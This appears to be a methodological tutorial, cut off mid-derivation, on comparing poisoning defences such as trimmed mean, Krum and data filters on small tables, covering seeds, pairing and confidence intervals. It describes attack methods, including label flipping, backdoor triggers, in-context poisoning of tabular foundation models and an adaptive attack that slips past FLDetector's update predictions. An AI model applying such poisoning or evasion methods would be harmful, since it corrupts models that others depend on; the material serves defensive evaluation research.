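# Comparing robust aggregation and data filtering on small datasets: random seeds, confidence intervals, paired tests and effect sizes

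## Robust aggregation, data filtering and why their scores vary

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts a machine-learning model's training data, or the updates that computers send while training it, so that the finished model performs badly. Defenders have two broad responses. Robust aggregation accepts every contribution but combines them by a rule that limits how far a few corrupt ones can shift the result. Data filtering searches the training data for suspect rows and removes them before or during training.

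Researchers usually compare defences by poisoning some datasets, training a model under each defence and measuring its accuracy. Many of these datasets are tables of a few hundred or a few thousand rows. On a table that small, accuracy can vary by several percentage points between runs that differ only in their random choices, so a two-point lead for one defence may mean very little.

### How an attacker poisons a model

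Each row of a training table describes one case by its features (the measured columns) and carries a label, the answer the model has to learn. In BreastCancer, a widely used table of 569 tumour samples, 30 features describe the cells and the label is benign or malignant. In the simplest attack, label flipping, the attacker changes some of the labels but none of the features. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, flipped 20% of the training labels, choosing the flips that did the most harm. The average error of a linear classifier rose 2.8-fold on BreastCancer and 4.5-fold on Spambase, a table of 4,100 emails. An attacker with more access can also alter the features of existing rows or insert new rows.

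Corruption can also enter after the data, in the updates used to train a model. In distributed training, a central server sends the current model to many machines, called workers. Each worker uses its own share of the data to compute an update, a list of numbers for adjusting the model, and the server combines the updates and applies the result. Federated learning works this way so that phones, banks or hospitals can train a shared model without handing over their records. A corrupt worker can ignore its data and send arbitrary numbers. Computer scientists call such a worker Byzantine and usually assume it behaves as harmfully as possible. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018), for example, corrupt workers may know the whole system and collude. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker who can only spoil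 a worker's data is much weaker than one who can rewrite its updates.

Attackers also have different goals. The taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates availability attacks, which degrade the model on all inputs, from targeted attacks, which change its answers on a few chosen inputs. In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only when an input contains a trigger the attacker planted. Plain accuracy easily reveals an availability attack but can miss targeted and backdoor attacks. For those, researchers report the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's target inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

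*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) shows that one mislabelled row can overturn a correct prediction. Tabular foundation models read a labelled table as context and predict the label of a new row without any training on that table. Alparslan replaced one context row with a copy of the target row that carried the wrong label, and repeated this for many target rows across 30 public datasets. On average, this overturned 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's, while performance on the other test rows hardly changed. A copy with the true label overturned almost none, so the wrong label caused the errors. The poisoned rows also changed the predictions of a random forest trained on them almost every time, but hardly ever those of a logistic regression.

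### Robust aggregation

Suppose five workers each send an update for one model parameter: 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 10. The fifth worker is corrupt. The four honest updates average 1.05, so a good aggregation rule should return something near that.

Plain averaging returns 14.2 / 5 = 2.84. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that if the server adds up the updates with any fixed non-zero weights, one corrupt worker who knows the other updates can force any result. The fifth worker could make this average −1, and so push the model in the wrong direction, by sending −9.2.

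The median is the middle value after sorting, here 1.1. Real updates contain thousands of numbers or more, so the coordinate-wise median takes the median of each position separately. The trimmed mean sorts the values at each position, discards a fraction β at each end and averages the rest. With five workers and β = 0.2, it drops 0.9 and 10 and averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which again gives 1.1.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, chooses the one worker's entire update that has the lowest score. If there are n workers and the server must withstand f corrupt ones, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates closest to it. Here n = 5 and f = 1, so each score uses the two nearest updates. The update 1.0 lies 0.1 away from both 0.9 and 1.1, so it scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The update 1.1 also scores 0.02, while 0.9 and 1.2 score 0.05 and the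 corrupt 10 scores about 157. Krum breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered worker and returns 1.0.

Looking only at near neighbours guards against two colluding workers, who can defeat a simpler rule that picks the update closest to all the others. One worker sends an enormous value, which drags the centre of the whole group away from the honest updates, and the other sends exactly that centre, which the simpler rule then picks.

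| Rule | Result if the corrupt worker sends 10 | Result if it sends −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.84 | −1.16 |
| Median | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one value dropped at each end | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Whatever the fifth worker sends, the median and the trimmed mean of these five numbers stay between 1.0 and 1.1. The trimmed mean gives this protection only if it discards at least as many values at each end as there are corrupt workers. Krum's guarantee for f corrupt workers among n requires 2f + 2 < n, so it covers one corrupt worker among five but none among four. It also requires the honest updates to vary little compared with the size of the true update, which is harder to achieve when each worker computes its update from a handful of rows.

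Small datasets also limit how accurate robust aggregation can be. Yin and colleagues showed that, for a well-behaved class of problems, no algorithm can push the error in the learned parameters below roughly α/√n + 1/√(nm), where m is the number of workers, n is the number of rows each one holds and α is the corrupt fraction. The second term shrinks as the total amount of data grows. For a given α, the first term, which comes from corruption, shrinks only when each worker has more rows. Dividing 500 rows among 50 workers leaves ten rows each, and adding more workers would not reduce the first term. Corrupt workers also don't have to send obvious outliers, and according to NIST, determined attackers can get past robust aggregation rules by accounting for the defence when they search for a harmful update.

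Aggregation can also refer to a defence that needs no workers. Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training rows into k separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the k models vote on every prediction. A fixed function of a row's contents decides which part it joins, so adding or deleting one row changes at most one vote. If 38 of 50 models vote for one class and 12 for the other, and ties go to the leading class, the attacker has to turn more than (38 − 12) / 2 = 13 votes to change the prediction. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to survive any 13 insertions or deletions. Altering an existing row counts as one deletion plus one insertion, so the guarantee covers only six altered rows.

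Voting lowers accuracy more when rows are scarce, because each of the k models trains on only 1/k of them. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that the number of models a defender can use without losing accuracy depends on how much data there is relative to how much the task requires. A defender may be able to use fifty models with a million images, but with 500 table rows each model would train on only ten.

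### Data filtering

Filters need some sign that a row is bad, and the common ones use distance, loss or the labels of neighbouring rows.

A distance filter computes the centre of each class, meaning the average features of all rows with that label, and removes rows that lie too far from their own centre. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studied two versions. The sphere filter removes every row outside a fixed radius, and the slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two class centres. In practice, the defender has to estimate the centres from data that already contains poisoned rows. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, with poisoned rows equal to 30% of the clean data, filters using the true centres kept the test error to at most 4% against every attack the researchers tried. When the filter estimated the centres from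 the poisoned data, an attack raised the error to 40%. With 5% poison or less, the researchers could still certify that the estimated-centre filter was robust on this dataset.

A loss filter removes the rows that the model fits worst. The best-known example is TRIM, which Jagielski and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, designed for regression, the prediction of a number instead of a class. TRIM fits a model to a random subset of the rows, finds the rows with the smallest errors under that model, refits on those and repeats. The defender has to choose how many rows to keep, which means guessing how many are poisoned. With 400 good rows and 40 poisoned ones, a correct guess of 10% poison relative to the good rows makes TRIM keep 440 / 1.10 = 400 rows. A guess of 4% makes it keep 423, so at least 23 poisoned rows survive, while a guess of 20% makes it keep 366 and remove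 at least 34 good ones. In the experiments in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), test error rose when the guess was too low or too high. Most filters for regression also depend on this guess. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, found that against attacks designed to be inconspicuous, a defended model sometimes did worse than one with no defence.

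A neighbour filter marks a row as suspect if its label differs from those of most of the k rows most similar to it. Paudice and colleagues used this test to relabel rows instead of deleting them. With 20% of the labels flipped, their method brought the error on BreastCancer and Spambase back close to its level on clean data. They used 100 trusted rows to choose k, so the defence assumes that some trusted data is available. Without an attack, the method made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it relabelled some good rows where the two classes overlap.

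That loss of good rows is a constant drawback of filtering. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured it on CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images) after an attack that flipped 1,500 labels to plant a backdoor. SPECTRE, a strong published filter, stopped the attack by deleting 20% of every class, or 10,000 images, at least 8,500 of which had correct labels. A filter that compared each image with class centres, using features from a network that had never seen the labels, deleted about 6% and left a model with a lower attack success rate and higher accuracy on ordinary test images. These results are for one pair of classes; on three harder pairs, about a quarter of the attack survived. According to *SAGE* (2026), over-filtering is typical of methods that have no verified examples to work from.

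A dataset of 50,000 images can lose 20% of its examples with less harm than a table of 400 rows can. Deleting 80 of those 400 rows may reduce accuracy more than the poison did, particularly if the filter tends to remove unusual rows and one class is rare. Dey and Islam found that a filter can be better at detecting poisoned rows and still leave a more dangerous model. In one comparison, the filter with the better detection score left 2.6 times the attack success. It is therefore better to compare filters by the scores of the models trained on the data they keep. Aggregation methods, which have no detection score, are also best compared by the scores of the trained models.

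### Why scores on small tables are noisy

A small tabular benchmark is a collection of tables with a few hundred to a few thousand rows each. Such tables are common. The smallest of Alparslan's 30 datasets has 540 rows, and he cut the larger ones to at most 3,000. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes TabArena, a current benchmark of 51 tables, 17 of which have fewer than 2,500 rows. According to *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), evaluation on too few samples is widespread across machine learning, including tabular research.

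Some rows of each table must be kept out of training and used for testing. The score therefore depends partly on chance: which rows are used for testing, which are left for training, and the random steps in training itself. A seed is a number that fixes these choices for one run. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found that data sampling, the model's random starting point and the choice of its settings all had a marked effect on benchmark results. In a poisoning experiment, the score also depends on which rows the attacker chooses.

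The luck of the test rows is the easiest part to calculate. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of the scores from their average (strictly, the square root of the average squared distance). Suppose that a model classifies any new row correctly with probability p and that the test set holds m independent rows. The number of correct answers then behaves like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin, and the accuracy has standard deviation

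√( p(1 − p) / m ).

For a model that is right 85% of the time, the standard deviation of its accuracy on a test set of 100 rows is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. On around a third of such test sets, the same model would score 81% or lower, or 89% or higher. Halving this noise takes four times as many rows. The standard deviation is 1.1 points with 1,000 test rows and under 0.4 with the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, so reporting one run may do little harm on large image sets but a lot on small tables.

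Attack success rates can be even noisier, because they are computed from fewer rows and are often closer to 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest. Alparslan's experiment had about 44 attacked rows per dataset. At a success rate of 53%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 7.5 points for a single dataset. His overall figure varies much less because it is an average over 30 datasets.

The formula describes scores on fresh test rows and can misstate the spread in other setups. If a researcher trains repeatedly and scores every model on the same test set, the scores spread less than the formula predicts, because many rows are so easy or so hard that every model agrees on them. Suppose that, of 100 test rows, 80 always come out right, 10 always come out wrong, and 10 come out right half the time at random. Average accuracy is 85%, but only the last 10 rows vary, so the standard deviation is 1.6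 points instead of the predicted 3.6. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that, in 60,000 training runs on CIFAR-10, the formula overstated the variance (the square of the standard deviation) about 2.5-fold. A low spread across training runs on one fixed test set is therefore weak evidence of how the defence would do on different rows. Drawing new training rows for each run increases the spread, because some training samples yield better models than others, and this variation adds to the variation from the test rows.

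The obvious remedy is to run the experiment many times and average the scores. Cross-validation does this by dividing the table into equal parts, using each part once as the test set and averaging the results. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* notes that this gives a less variable estimate than a single split. The TabArena protocol repeats three-fold cross-validation ten times on its 17 smallest tables, which gives 30 scores per table, compared with nine for each larger table.

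The standard error measures how uncertain an average is. It is the standard deviation the average would have if someone repeated the entire set of runs many times. For independent scores, it equals the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number, so 25 scores with a standard deviation of 3.6 points have a standard error of 0.72 points. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. For the 25 scores, the 95% interval would extend about 1.5 points either side of the average.

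Researchers comparing two methods often report a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equally good. A p-value of 0.03 means that two equally good methods would show a difference at least this large in about 3 experiments out of 100. It does not mean that there is a 3% chance that the defence is useless.

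## Setting up the trials: the attack, the baseline and what each seed changes

More trials reduce noise, but they don't fix a bad design. If the attack is too weak to harm any model, the baseline is badly trained, or the researcher has tuned the defence on the test rows, even a thousand trials will only give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

In this invented example, a table has 500 rows and two classes. Each trial uses 400 rows for training and the other 100 for testing. Ten workers each get 40 of the training rows, and two of the workers are corrupt. The researcher wants to know whether the server gets a more accurate model by combining the workers' updates with a trimmed mean than by simply averaging them.

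### The claim and the metric

The claim "trimmed mean is more robust" is too vague for an experiment to refute. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises researchers to write down a falsifiable hypothesis before the first run. In the constructed example, the hypothesis might be that trimmed mean gives a higher average test accuracy on this table than plain averaging does when two of the ten workers train on flipped labels.

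Krishnamachari also recommends choosing one primary metric in advance, along with a few secondary metrics to report regardless of the results. Candidates for a defence evaluation include accuracy under attack, attack success rate, clean accuracy, the share of poisoned rows a filter catches and running time. A researcher who looks at all of them before choosing can usually find one on which the new defence wins.

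For a backdoor attack, the attack success rate needs to be reported with clean accuracy, because a defence can remove any backdoor by destroying the model's accuracy. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers that propose backdoor defences. Only about 48% of those from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences reported clean accuracy.

Overall accuracy can mislead when one class is rare. If 90 of 100 test rows are benign, a model that always answers "benign" scores 90%, but its mean per-class accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, is 50%. Khan and colleagues deleted 90% of the training images from every CIFAR-10 class except one, then attacked a model that used trimmed mean. Overall accuracy under attack was 48%, compared with 43% on the full, balanced data, so the model seemed more robust, but its mean per-class accuracy was 27%. Accuracy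 on the one large class had stayed fairly high under attack and dominated the overall figure.

The written plan should also cover trials that fail. On a small table, for example, a filter may delete every row of a rare class and crash the training code. Krishnamachari advises fixing the rules for exclusion beforehand, never excluding a trial because of its score, and reporting how many trials were lost. A crash caused by the defence is a result, since a user of that defence would have had the same crash. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing aggregation rules, offers a convenient form for such a plan, with a single configuration file that sets the number of workers, how the data are divided, the attack, the aggregation rule, the training settings and the metrics.

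### The baseline, the clean run and a rival

A defence needs at least three other runs beside it: the undefended baseline under the same attack, the baseline without an attack, and the defence without an attack. For the constructed example, the four runs are:

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | A | B |
| Trimmed mean | C | D |

A and B are the undefended model's accuracy without and with the attack, and C and D are the defended model's accuracy under the same two conditions. The damage from the attack is A − B, the accuracy lost by using the defence when there is no attack is A − C, and the defence's benefit under attack is D − B. If A − B is close to zero, even a useless defence will seem to withstand the attack.

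Papers often skip run C. Most papers in Abad and colleagues' survey did not discuss what the defence does to a clean model. When Abad and colleagues ran 13 defences without any attack on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, average accuracy ranged from under 4% to 82%, depending on the defence.

Comparing a poisoned model's clean accuracy before and after a defence can understate how much the defence lowers accuracy. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, tested this practice on BackdoorBench, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences on images. For each poisoned model, they trained a copy with the same settings and seed but at most ten poisoned images, then applied the same defence to both. Seven of the eight defences lowered the copy's accuracy, by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined most of the copies. One defence, SAU, lowered accuracy by 1.39 points on the poisoned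 model but by 2.70 on the copy.

Xu and colleagues also found that a badly trained baseline can hide the accuracy a defence loses. Training normally takes smaller and smaller steps towards the end, but BackdoorBench's settings never reduced the step size for three of its sixteen attacks, so the attacked models finished undertrained. Several of the defences train the model further on clean data, which made up for the missing training and left the defended models scoring higher than the undefended ones. On the unpoisoned copies for one of these attacks, three such defences raised accuracy by 1.84 points on average. After Xu and colleagues corrected only the step-size setting, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. At least two published papers had relied on these undertrained models to claim that their defence doesn't reduce accuracy. The equivalent mistake on a small table would be to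 give the defended model a well-chosen regularisation strength (the setting that stops a model from fitting noise) and leave the baseline at a poor default.

A researcher also needs to compare the method with another strong defence, because almost any defence beats having none. Some of the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed compared their method with no other defence, and the newest of the five most popular choices for comparison dates from 2021. In the constructed example, a sensible choice would be the coordinate-wise median or a neighbour filter that each worker applies to its own rows.

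### An attack that knows the defence

Trimmed mean may still be unsafe even if it stops an attack designed for plain averaging. It also has to be tested against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows which defence is in use and plans for it. Abad and colleagues report that only about 58% of the backdoor defences they surveyed had been tested this way.

An adaptive attacker facing trimmed mean avoids extreme values because the server discards them. Khan and colleagues compared two such attacks. In the simpler one, the corrupt workers estimate the average honest update and push in the opposite direction by a scaled amount. In the stronger one, they choose the direction from the data and search each round for the largest push that the aggregation rule still lets through. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with data spread very unevenly over the workers, trimmed mean reached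 86% accuracy without an attack. With 20% of the workers corrupt, the simpler attack reduced this to 59% and the stronger one to 51%.

An attacker that adapts to each defence should have the same knowledge every time, control the same number of rows or workers and face the same limits on what it may change. Only its strategy should differ.

Studies of robust aggregation often let corrupt workers send arbitrary numbers, while studies of data filtering let the attacker change rows, so their published results are not comparable. One fair choice is an attacker who can only change training rows, since both kinds of defence can be tested against it. Even then, the result depends on how the bad rows are spread across workers. Suppose there are ten workers and the attacker flips 40 of the 400 training labels. If two workers hold all 40, their updates stand out and trimmed mean has outliers to discard.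 If each worker holds four, no worker stands out and trimming does little. A filter that examines the pooled table gets the same 40 bad rows in both cases. Reporting only "10% poisoned" therefore omits a detail that may decide the comparison.

In the constructed example, the attacker controls the 80 rows held by the two corrupt workers and may flip up to 40 of their labels, choosing the flips that do the most harm to the method it faces. It cannot rewrite the updates. If it could, plain averaging would fail so badly that trimmed mean's advantage would be obvious without statistics.

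It also helps to run the attack at several strengths. Abad and colleagues poisoned 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of the data. On 400 rows, 0.5% is two rows and 1% is four, so the small shares common in image research may have no measurable effect on a small table. Weak and old attacks are still worth including. Abad and colleagues found that BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest backdoor attacks, still had a 94% success rate against one clustering defence.

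### What a survey of 50 defences found

Khan and colleagues read 50 papers from leading venues that propose defences for federated learning, and identified six weaknesses in the papers' evaluations. They then re-evaluated trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover to see how much each weakness mattered. FLDetector predicts each worker's next update from its past ones and removes workers whose updates differ too much from the prediction. FedRecover repairs a model after an attack by estimating, from stored updates, how training would have gone without the corrupt workers.

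| Weakness | Share of the 50 papers | What the re-evaluation found |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets that are hard to poison | About 30% relied on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | With 20% of workers corrupt, trimmed mean lost under 1% accuracy on MNIST and up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
| The same mix of data at every worker | About 50% | Trimmed mean's accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST fell from 80% to 59% as the workers' data became more uneven |
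| A training algorithm that learns slowly | About 40% | The same attack took MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81% with slow training, but from 98% to 96% with fast training |
| Only small federations of workers | 76% left out settings with thousands of devices | With some 300,000 devices, an attack had no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 5% were corrupt |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | An adaptive attack made FLDetector miss every corrupt worker on three of four datasets under fast training |
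| Only one overall accuracy figure | 96% did not report accuracy for individual workers | Under attack, most workers' accuracy was below the overall figure of 66% |

These weaknesses do not all favour the defence. Slow training gives the attacker more rounds to do harm, so it exaggerates the attack's effect and leaves a defence more damage to repair. With the fast algorithm, FedRecover restored the MNIST model completely, but the attack had hardly harmed that model.

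The FLDetector result shows how an adaptive attack works. A corrupt worker can calculate the server's prediction of its update, then send that prediction plus a harmful change no larger than the prediction errors for honest workers. Detection failures also affect FedRecover, which relies on a detector to identify the workers to leave out. When the detector missed 30% of the corrupt workers and wrongly removed 30% of the honest ones, FedRecover reached 67% accuracy, compared with 82% for a model that was not attacked.

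FedRecover also shows why a strong baseline matters. Khan and colleagues compared it with the obvious alternative of discarding the model and retraining with only the honest workers. When both methods used the same number of fresh updates from the workers, FedRecover reached about 76% and retraining about 80%.

All of this evidence comes from images and text, mostly with neural networks. The percentages will not carry over to tables of 500 rows, but the mechanisms probably will. A table whose two classes are far apart is as hard to poison as MNIST, so every defence will look good on it. Comparing the undefended model's performance with and without the attack shows whether a dataset has this problem.

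### Tuning without the test rows or the true poisoned share

Most defences have a setting that someone must choose, such as the number of values to trim, the radius of a distance filter or the number of neighbours to consult. This setting often amounts to a guess about how much poison there is, as it does for TRIM. In Khan and colleagues' description of trimmed mean, the server discards as many values at each end as there are corrupt workers. A researcher who runs the attack knows that number but a real server doesn't, so using it in a trial measures how well the defence works when its user guesses correctly.

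In the constructed example, the server is set before any run to trim three values at each end, which protects against up to three corrupt workers out of ten. The attack uses only two. Trimming three leaves the middle four of the ten values to average, so the result is slightly noisier than if the server trimmed two. A fuller study would also report results for trimming two, four and one at each end, including the failure at one, where the attack has more corrupt workers than the trimming can handle.

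Tuning on the test rows is a more familiar mistake and can have a large effect. Xu and colleagues give the example of ANP, a defence that switches off suspicious parts of a network. BackdoorBench picks ANP's threshold using the attack success rate on the test set, which no real defender could do. With this threshold, ANP lowered the unpoisoned copy's accuracy by 2.49 points. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that doesn't use the attack success rate, accuracy fell by 6.44 points. They had predicted in writing that the two rules would agree to within a point, and they reported that the prediction failed.

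The danger grows as the test set shrinks. Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good settings of a defence, and chance moves each one's test score independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 3.1 points, above the true value, so the researcher would report a gain of about three points that is due only to chance.

The remedy is to tune on validation rows held back from the training set, but these may be poisoned too. If the attacker has flipped 40 of the 400 training labels and 80 rows are held back at random, about eight of those will have wrong labels, and a perfect model would score only about 90% on them. Tuning on these rows also favours settings that fit the attacker's labels. Some defences avoid this by assuming that the user has a few trusted rows. That can be realistic, but 100 trusted rows, the number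 Paudice and colleagues used, would be a quarter of this training set. If the defence gets trusted rows, the baseline should be allowed to train on them as well.

Information can also leak from the test rows without any tuning. Krishnamachari's rule is to split the table before any other processing. A distance filter that computes its class centres from all 500 rows has used 100 clean rows that no defender would have. Rescaling features or filling in missing values using all the rows causes the same problem. Rows that describe the same patient or device should all go to the same side of the split, because otherwise the model can do well on test rows by memorising related training rows. Poisoning comes after the split and changes only the training rows, since a flipped test label would make a correct prediction count as an error.

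Finally, every method should get the same amount of tuning. Abad and colleagues left all defences at their default settings, which they considered the only fair option for so many methods, but they accept that this probably understated how well several of them can perform. Training on a small tabular dataset takes seconds, so it is better to try the same number of settings for each method, including the baseline, on the same validation rows.

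### What a seed can change

A seed can fix several separate things, and papers that report "five seeds" often don't say which. In a poisoning experiment on a table, the random choices are:

| Random choice | What it decides | Same for every method within a trial? |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Which rows are for training and which for testing | Yes |
| Allocation | Which worker holds which training rows | Yes |
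| Corruption | Which workers are corrupt, or which rows the attacker controls | Yes |
| Attack noise | Random starting points and noise in the attacker's search | Yes |
| Initialisation | The model's parameters before training | Yes, if the models have the same form |
| Data order | The order in which training visits the rows | Yes, as far as possible |
| Defence | Random steps inside the defence, such as TRIM's first random subset | No, each defence has its own |

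The choices are not equally important. In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues measured the effects of the main ones in training without poisoning, on two image tasks, two text tasks and one on predicting how proteins bind. For each source of randomness, they trained 200 times, changing only that source. To imitate fresh data, they drew training rows at random with replacement and tested on the rows left out.

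Data sampling caused the most variation on these tasks. Changing the initialisation generally produced less than half as much variance (less than about 71% of the standard deviation), and changing the data order had a similar effect. Bouthillier and colleagues also repeated the whole search for good settings 20 times with each of three common search methods, and on average the results varied about as much as they did with the initialisation. These contributions overlap, so they do not add up to the total.

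The study is five years old and used neural networks, but data sampling probably matters even more, relative to other sources of variation, on small tables. Their test sets are tiny, and many of the models used on them have hardly any randomness. Logistic regression, trained until it stops improving, ends at practically the same parameters from any starting point. Thirty seeds that change only its initialisation would give thirty identical scores and a standard deviation of zero. The result would look stable but would not show how the score changes with other rows or other attacks.

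Bouthillier and colleagues therefore advise researchers to vary as many sources of variation as they can. Ideally that includes retuning in every trial, which takes a lot of computation. They found that researchers who tune only once still get closer to the ideal estimate if they vary everything else, using about one fifty-first of the computation. On a table of 500 rows, retuning in every trial is often feasible anyway.

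### How to build a pair

Running both methods on the same split, with the same corrupt workers, removes differences unrelated to the methods. If the test set happens to contain many difficult rows, both scores fall, but the difference between them changes much less. Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers.

Starting both programs from the same seed often fails to give them the same random choices. A random number generator produces a fixed sequence, and each request takes the next number. Suppose the sequence begins 0.31, 0.84, 0.07, 0.66. The undefended program uses the first two numbers to poison the data and the third, 0.07, to initialise the model. The program with a filter also uses the first two for the poison, but the filter then takes 0.07 for a random step of its own, so the model starts from 0.66. From then on, everything random differs between the two programs,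 including the data order and any noise the attacker adds in later rounds. If one generator serves all the trials in turn, the split in the next trial changes as well. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes the same fault in population simulations, where any change that uses more random numbers shifts every later draw.

Krishnamachari solves this by generating the shared conditions once per trial, replaying them for every method, and giving each method a separate generator for its own random steps. In a poisoning experiment, the researcher first creates and saves the split, the allocation and the list of corrupt workers, then gives the same lists to both methods. Each row of the table of random choices gets its own generator, seeded with the trial number and a number for the component. Trial 12 then has the same split whatever the filter does and however many defences the researcher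 adds later.

Filters also change the shuffling order because they delete rows. If the filter removes 30 of the 400 training rows, the program shuffles 370 rows instead of 400, and even the same generator will produce an unrelated order. One solution is to give every row its own random number at the start of the trial and visit the rows in order of those numbers. The remaining 370 rows then keep the same relative order as in the undefended run. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) extends this idea in models of disease, using a separate random number for each decision by each simulated person at each time step.

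A simple test will show whether the pairing works. Write a fake defence that draws a thousand random numbers, throws them away and changes nothing else. Its scores should match the baseline's exactly in every trial. If they don't, the streams are tangled somewhere. (On graphics processors small differences can remain even when the code is right, because parallel calculations may finish in a different order.)

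An adaptive attack limits how much paired runs can share, because the attacker flips different labels against different methods. The runs can still share the same corrupt workers, the rows those workers hold, the number of flips and the attacker's random draws.

Pairing does not always help. Xu and colleagues gave each poisoned model and its unpoisoned copy the same seed, but this did not narrow their intervals. The seed fixed the settings and the data order, but the two networks still ended up quite different. CIFAR-10 also has a fixed test set of 10,000 images, so the two scores had no variation from the split to share. On a small table with a new split in each trial, the split is usually the largest source of noise, and sharing it should make the two scores rise and fall together. The more strongly the scores are correlated, the narrower the interval on their difference.

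### One shared seed is not a repeated experiment

Pairing makes a single comparison fairer, but measuring how much the result would change in another trial requires repeating the comparison with a new seed each time. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), a study of factory and call-centre simulations, explains that the two results within a pair are correlated because they share random numbers, while the differences are independent across pairs because every pair starts from a different seed.

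Published papers sometimes confuse making a comparison fair with measuring its reliability. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against backdoors in federated learning. The checklist that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires with each paper includes a question on whether the paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. Wan and colleagues answered "Yes" because they had used the same random seed for all the defences. A shared seed helps make the comparison fair, but it gives only one difference per experiment, and spread cannot be measured from one number. Under the checklist's own guidelines, printed below the answer, "Yes" is for papers with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, and papers should state which sources of variation the error bars capture. The defence may still be good, but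 a shared seed cannot show how reliable its lead is.

Abad and colleagues ran each of a set of defences ten times against the same backdoor attack on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most of them, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half. A single run could therefore give a reliable clean accuracy but a misleading attack success rate.

Thirty trials with 100 test rows each give 3,000 predictions per method, but not 3,000 independent observations, because the 100 predictions in one trial all come from one model trained on one poisoned dataset. Krishnamachari recommends reducing each independent run to one number and doing the statistics on those numbers, which leaves 30 paired differences here. Even these are not fully independent when all 30 trials split the same 500 rows.

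### The scores in the constructed example

In the constructed example, the researcher runs 30 trials. Each has a new split, a new allocation of rows to workers, a new pair of corrupt workers and a new initialisation, and both methods face the same conditions within a trial. The results, in percentage points of test accuracy under attack, are:

| | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy over 30 trials | 80.0 | 82.0 |
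| Standard deviation over 30 trials | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The mean paired difference is 2.0 points in favour of trimmed mean. With 100 test rows, that is two more correct predictions per trial.

The standard deviations are about what a test set of this size would produce. For a model with 80% accuracy, randomly sampling 100 test rows alone gives a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.040, or 4.0 points. Plain averaging varies somewhat more, because some pairs of corrupt workers do much more harm than others. Trimmed mean limits that harm, so its scores vary little beyond the variation from sampling the test rows.

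The correlation between the two methods' scores is 0.7. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that one score does not help to predict the other along a straight line and 1 means that the two move in perfect proportion. Here, when plain averaging scores one standard deviation (5 points) above its mean, trimmed mean scores on average 0.7 of its own standard deviation, or 2.8 points, above its mean. Five of the 30 constructed trials show the pattern:

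| Trial | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 80 | −4 |
| 2 | 73 | 78 | +5 |
| 3 | 81 | 84 | +3 |
| 4 | 86 | 88 | +2 |
| 5 | 76 | 80 | +4 |

Trimmed mean lost by four points in trial 1 and won by five in trial 2, so a researcher who ran only one of these trials could have reported either result.

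## Putting a confidence interval on the difference

Either method can score higher in a single trial, so the comparison has to use the average of all 30 paired differences, which is 2.0 points in favour of trimmed mean. A confidence interval shows how far that average may be from the true difference. Its width depends on how much the differences vary, how many trials there are and which formula the researcher uses.

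### The spread of a paired difference

Let A be plain averaging's score in a trial, B trimmed mean's score and d = B − A their difference. Writing Ā, B̄ and d̄ for the means over all trials, the distance of d from its mean is

d − d̄ = (B − B̄) − (A − Ā).

Squaring both sides gives

(d − d̄)² = (B − B̄)² + (A − Ā)² − 2(A − Ā)(B − B̄).

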